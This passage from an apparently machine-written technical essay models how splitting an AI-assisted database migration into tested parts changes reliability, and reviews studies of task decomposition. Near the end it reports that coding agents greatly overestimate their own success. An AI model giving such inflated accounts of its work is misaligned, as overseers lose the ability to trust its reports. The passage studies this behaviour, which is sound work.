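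Overall, 62% of the files got new code, and 61% of that code ran, so only 38% of the original files ended up with running code. Some of that code may still be wrong. Functions and procedures often failed because the model had written them for tables that differed from the actual ones.

### The four parts with and without checks

If nobody checks the work and the handovers lose nothing, the chance that all four parts of the theatre's migration are right is 0.97 × 0.92 × 0.60 × 0.85, or about 46%. If the team instead tests each part, with tests that accept 10% of wrong results and reject 5% of right ones, and retries are independent, that chance rises to about 91% by the acceptance formula. The four parts then take 5.1 attempts in total on average.

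Tests that send one request at a time will probably do worse than this on the write path. If they miss half of the incorrect write paths, the success rate for the whole job drops to about 72%.

| Part | One attempt is right | Accepted result is right | Accepted result is right, weaker tests on the write path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schema mapping | 97% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Read path | 92% | 99.1% | 99.1% |
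| Write path | 60% | 93.4% | 74.0% |
| Backfill | 85% | 98.2% | 98.2% |
| Whole job | 46% | 91% | 72% |

With the weaker tests, nearly all of the risk is in the write path. The job would succeed 97% of the time if the write path were always right, but only 74% of the time if the other three parts were always right instead.

### Two possible cuts

Dividing the schema mapping would help little, even though everything else depends on it. Even if the division made every accepted mapping right, the job's reliability would rise only from 71.8% to 72.0%.

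Splitting the write path offers much more. The team could separate ordinary changes, such as correcting a name or cancelling a booking, from the code that claims a seat. Replaying recorded requests checks ordinary changes fairly well. Suppose those tests miss only 10% of wrong results, while the tests on the seat-claiming code still miss half. If the model gets ordinary changes right 85% of the time, 98.2% of the accepted results are right. If it gets the seat-claiming code right 80% of the time, the figure is 88.4%. The whole job is then right about 84% of the time.

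With this cut, both parts are right 68% of the time, compared with 60% for the undivided write path, and one part has a better check. The next table separates these two effects by including a pair of parts that together are no more reliable than the undivided path.

| Reliability of the two parts | Both have the weaker check | One has the better check |
|---|---|---|
| 77.5% each (60% together) | 73% | 82% |
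| 85% and 80% (68% together) | 78% | 84% |

Splitting the task without changing the reliability or the checks raises the chance of success by about one percentage point. Most of the gain comes from the better check. Stopping for tests between the two parts of a single session would raise that chance to 82%. Starting a fresh session for the second part adds only about two points, and only if it makes the parts more reliable.

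A better test would help more than either split. If the team wrote a test that sent simultaneous requests and caught 90% of the wrong write paths, the undivided job would be back at 91%.

### When the new boundary stops paying

The new boundary can also introduce mistakes. For example, one session may lock a seat in a way that another session's code ignores. If x is the probability that the boundary adds a mistake that no test catches, the divided job succeeds with probability 0.841 × (1 − x). This equals the undivided job's 0.718 when x is about 15%, so if x is higher, the team should not split the write path.

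The limit is much stricter if the team could run the better check partway through a single session. A fresh session then raises the job only from 82% to 84%, and an x of 3% cancels that gain. For the schema mapping, an x of 0.3% would cancel the benefit of even a perfect division.

The team has little evidence for estimating x, but should not assume it is tiny. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gave models 400 tasks to divide among subagents, and had another model grade how well they divided the work, assigned it and combined the results. The models got consistently lower grades for combining the results than for dividing or assigning the work. The tasks mostly involved research, mathematics and long documents, so the finding may not carry over exactly to code.

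In *Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning*, Hernández-Gutiérrez, Nikitin and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3 70B, an open model from 2024, split puzzles, solve the pieces and merge the answers. When the model had to join one letter from each word in a list, splitting did not help below 20 words but did at 50. When it had to replace each word with its length and then reverse the list, splitting began to help between five and seven words. So even for one model, a size limit that suits one kind of task may be wrong for another.

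### Uncertain estimates

The team's estimates are ranges, so the team should repeat the calculation at both ends. In this table, the tests again miss half of the mistakes in the write path or, after the split, in the part of it that claims seats.

| | Pessimistic | Middle | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schema mapping | 93% | 97% | 99% |
| Read path | 85% | 92% | 97% |
| Write path, whole | 40% | 60% | 80% |
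| Write path, two parts | 70% and 60% | 85% and 80% | 93% and 90% |
| Backfill | 70% | 85% | 95% |
| Job without checks | 22% | 46% | 73% |
| Job with checks, write path whole | 52% | 72% | 88% |
| Job with checks, write path cut | 66% | 84% | 93% |
| Boundary mistakes at which the cut stops paying | 21% | 15% | 6% |

The cut helps in all three cases, so the team doesn't need precise estimates to choose it. But the better the model is, the fewer mistakes the boundary can add before the cut does more harm than good, so a cut that helps now may do harm with next year's model.

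Varying one estimate at a time shows which ones are worth refining with more trials. The undivided job's success rate rises from 71% to 72% as the schema mapping's reliability rises from 90% to 99%. It rises from 54% to 86% as the write path's reliability rises from 40% to 80%, and falls from 80% to 65% as the share of wrong write paths that the tests miss rises from 30% to 70%.

More trials of the schema mapping would therefore be wasted effort. The team would learn more by planting ten realistic concurrency mistakes in a correct write path. If the tests catch all ten, the team can be 95% confident that the tests miss less than 26% of such mistakes. If the other middle estimates are right, the undivided job would then have at least an 82% chance of success.

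### Retries that repeat the same mistake

These figures all assume that retries are independent, but METR's repeated runs suggest that attempts at the same task tend to have the same outcome. At the opposite extreme from independence, the model makes the same mistake every time it tries a part, and the tests either always accept that mistake or always reject it. Correct results still pass, on a second attempt if necessary. With the middle estimates, the job then ends in one of three ways.

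| Outcome | Write path whole | Write path cut |
|---|---|---|
| Everything is right | 45.5% | 51.6% |
| The job finishes with a hidden mistake | 17.0% | 9.2% |
| The job stops at a part that the tests keep rejecting | 37.5% | 39.2% |

Retries no longer raise the chance of a correct job. The checks are still useful because they show the team which parts to reassign from the model. If a programmer who is right 99% of the time does every part that the tests reject, the job succeeds 78% of the time if the write path stays whole and 86% if it is cut. The programmer would do about four or five parts for every ten migrations. The cut is now worth making only if the boundary adds mistakes less than about 10% of the time.

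Both of those success rates are higher than the 72% and 84% for independent retries. So with a weak test, handing over after the first rejection can be better than letting the model continue.

### The procedure in order

These calculations lead to a procedure with five steps:

1. Find the boundaries where a test can check the work before anything else depends on it.
2. Estimate, as ranges, how reliable the model is on each piece and how many wrong results the check on that piece would accept.
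3. Improve the check on the piece with the most undetected mistakes, or cut the piece so that part of it gets a better check.
4. Merge neighbouring pieces if the boundary between them costs more than it saves.
5. Give a person whatever is still too unreliable at the pessimistic end of its range.

Ordinary software can do part of the first step. Grynets and colleagues used a parser to divide 116 Oracle files into 1,037 units and record which units referred to which others. A language model looked for references only in the 16% of units that the parser couldn't read properly. The resulting graph puts the work into four phases, so that no unit comes before one it depends on. The program treats units that depend on one another in a circle as a single piece. The researchers have planned but not yet run a comparison to test whether following the graph makes migrations more successful.

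For the theatre, the third step leads to the write path, and the fourth suggests doing the schema mapping and the read path in one session. With separate sessions and checks, both are right 98.77% of the time. With one session and one check at the end, both are right 98.75% of the time, provided the read path's tests also catch nine in ten mapping mistakes. A handover that goes wrong once in 1,000 times would outweigh the benefit of the separate check. The team should still test the mapping before building the write path and the backfill on it.

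The fifth step applies to the seat-claiming code if the team can't improve its tests. The pessimistic estimate for that code is 60%, with half of the mistakes undetected, so it falls outside the model's operational design domain. If the middle estimates hold for everything else, giving this code to the programmer raises the estimated reliability of the whole job from 84% to 94%.

### Splitting only after a failure

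A team could also divide a piece only when the model fails at it. *ADaPT* (Prasad, Koller and colleagues, 2023) describes an early system of this kind. The model first attempts the whole task. If it reports failure, a planner divides the task into subtasks, usually three to five, and specifies whether all of them must succeed or only one needs to. The system then handles each subtask the same way, down to a fixed depth.

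They tested it with GPT-3.5 on simulated household tasks, online shopping and a game about crafting objects.

| Method | Household | Shopping | Crafting |
|---|---|---|---|
| No division | 43.3% | 32% | 19% |
| Division fixed in advance | 43.3% | 17% | 27% |
| Retrying the whole task | 47.8% | 30% | 15% |
| Division after failure | 71.6% | 44% | 52% |

Dividing after failure did best in all three sets of tasks and used about as many model calls as retrying the whole task. In the shopping tasks, a fixed division did much worse than no division. In the crafting game, the system divided complex recipes more deeply than simple ones. The model is very old, though, and current models would fail far fewer of these tasks.

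In *CodeDelegator* (2026), a long-lived planner gives each subtask to a fresh coding session and receives only validated results. The planner revises how the task is divided when a subtask reaches its retry limit or seems to have failed because of the division.

This approach is weak because it depends on noticing the failure. Suppose the theatre's model tries the whole write path once, and the team splits the path only if the tests reject the result. Because the tests miss half of the wrong write paths, the job succeeds about 75% of the time, compared with 84% if the team splits the path at the start. If the tests missed only 10% of mistakes in both the whole write path and its parts, the figures would be 91% and 93%. Postponing the split is therefore a reasonable way to save work when the tests are good, but a poor choice for the write path.

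### Retrying only the failed part

When a task is split into several parts, a part that fails can be repeated without repeating the others. *Runtime-Structured Task Decomposition for Agentic Coding Systems* (Asthana, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared three designs on two jobs, debugging a small program and diagnosing a server fault. The first design put the whole job in a single prompt. The second ran four or five subtasks in a fixed order and, after a failure, repeated the failed subtask and those after it. In the third, ordinary code checked the format of each result, stored it only if it passed, and repeated only the subtask that failed. These are the average token counts for the server fault, using GPT-4.

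| | Single prompt | Fixed order | Selective retry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run without a failure | 904 | 2,553 | 2,716 |
| Recovery from one failure | 904 | 1,632 | 436 |

Recovery used the most tokens with the fixed order, so dividing a job doesn't by itself reduce the tokens needed to repair failures. Selective retry used the fewest tokens for recovery but the most in a normal run. By these figures, it would use fewer tokens overall than the single prompt only if a run had about four failures, and fewer than the fixed order if there were more than about one failure in every seven runs.

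Real failures were rarer than that. The format check found none in 40 subtasks on the debugging job and two in 100 on the server fault, so the researchers simulated failures by removing a field from the input. All three designs gave the right answer in every run. The experiment therefore shows how much work recovery takes, but gives no evidence that selective retry makes a job more reliable.

A team can safely retry just the faulty part of a task only if no other work has used its result. If the write path fails the theatre's tests, the team can keep the accepted read path as it is. But if the team discovers a mistake in the schema mapping after the backfill, it has to recheck everything built on that mapping and probably redo much of it.

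### Planners that divide the task

Some systems let a model choose all the split points. In *LAGO* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a main agent divides a programming problem, gives each subtask to a specialised agent and verifies the results. It saves successful agents in a library for later problems. With a small open model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, LAGO solved about 60% of 150 problems from SWE-bench Verified. A simple loop with the same model solved 49%, and a stronger single-agent harness solved 57%.

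On 50 of these problems, Wu and colleagues also tested the system with parts removed. The full system solved 30, the version without division solved 26, and the version without the library solved 24. With so few problems, either difference could be due to chance.

The choice of planner may matter more. On 50 problems from SWE-Bench Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 34% alone and 50% when it also planned the division and passed the subtasks to other sessions. With a smaller model as planner, DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 34%, the same as without division. Training the smaller planner on successful divisions raised the rate to 40%, with five problems gained and two lost. The gains came mostly where the untrained planner had skipped verification or combined separate concerns in one subtask. The losses came from subtasks so narrow that the agent doing the work missed unusual cases.

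Planners can also learn from earlier runs without retraining. *MetaDecomp* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) stores procedures from successful runs, combines the ones that fit a new task, and revises the split as results come in. It used fewer tokens than two alternatives in all five test settings.

### Whether models can judge where to divide

*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models choose a suitable way to organise a task. The options were a fixed plan, a plan revised after each step, subgoals assigned to separate workers, and several complete attempts from which a judge picks the best. The table gives success rates on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified.

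| Method | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma-4-26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No plan | 38.4% | 17.9% | 12.7% |
| Model's plan, given only as text | 36.0% | 22.3% | 12.6% |
| Model's choice of method, enforced by the harness | 41.5% | 31.3% | 25.7% |
| Always subgoals for separate workers | 44.2% | 33.0% | 29.0% |

All three models would have done better if they had always used the same division into subgoals instead of choosing their own. Putting a plan in the prompt also helped much less than enforcing it with a harness. When the plan was only in the prompt, the agents carried out its steps in order in 12% to 25% of runs. However, the program that measured this agreed only modestly with human judges on a sample of household tasks.

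Always choosing the best of the four methods for each problem would have raised DeepSeek's success rate to 55.2%, but that figure includes the benefit of four attempts, because it counts a problem as solved if any method solved it. When Oota and colleagues allowed the best single method three retries, most of the difference between it and the perfect choice disappeared. A model's grade for a plan was also a poor predictor of the plan's success on household tasks, where the correlation between them was never above 0.18.

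An older comparison, *Select-Then-Decompose* (2025), found that code generation went best when the model chose each step after seeing the result of the previous one, while writing tasks went better with a plan made in advance. Together, these results suggest that a team should compare a few ways of splitting tasks on its own kind of work and have the harness enforce the best one.

Models are also poor at predicting where they will fail. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked three leading models of the time to estimate their chances of solving each of 100 problems from SWE-Bench Pro. After seeing the finished code, GPT-5.2-Codex estimated 73% on average, but only 35% of its solutions were right. The figures were 77% and 22% for Gemini 3 Pro, and 61% and 27% for Claude Opus 4.5.

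The models also estimated their chances of success before starting work. Given one problem a model will solve and one it won't, a random estimate ranks the first higher half the time. The three models' advance estimates did so 53% to 64% of the time, and with only 100 problems, even the best result could be chance. Estimates made after the work tended to be slightly worse, perhaps because plausible code is reassuring. The models usually became less confident as they worked, but by about the same amount whether they went on to succeed or fail.

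*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also reports that agents are overconfident. It concludes that their confidence scores can help rank tasks but need correcting before they can be read as probabilities.

Asking a reviewer to look for bugs worked better than asking whether the code was correct. It cut the share of failed solutions rated at least 70% likely to be correct from 72% to 45%, at roughly twice the cost. For the theatre's write path, the team could ask the reviewer for two requests that would book the same seat, because it can test that answer by running them.
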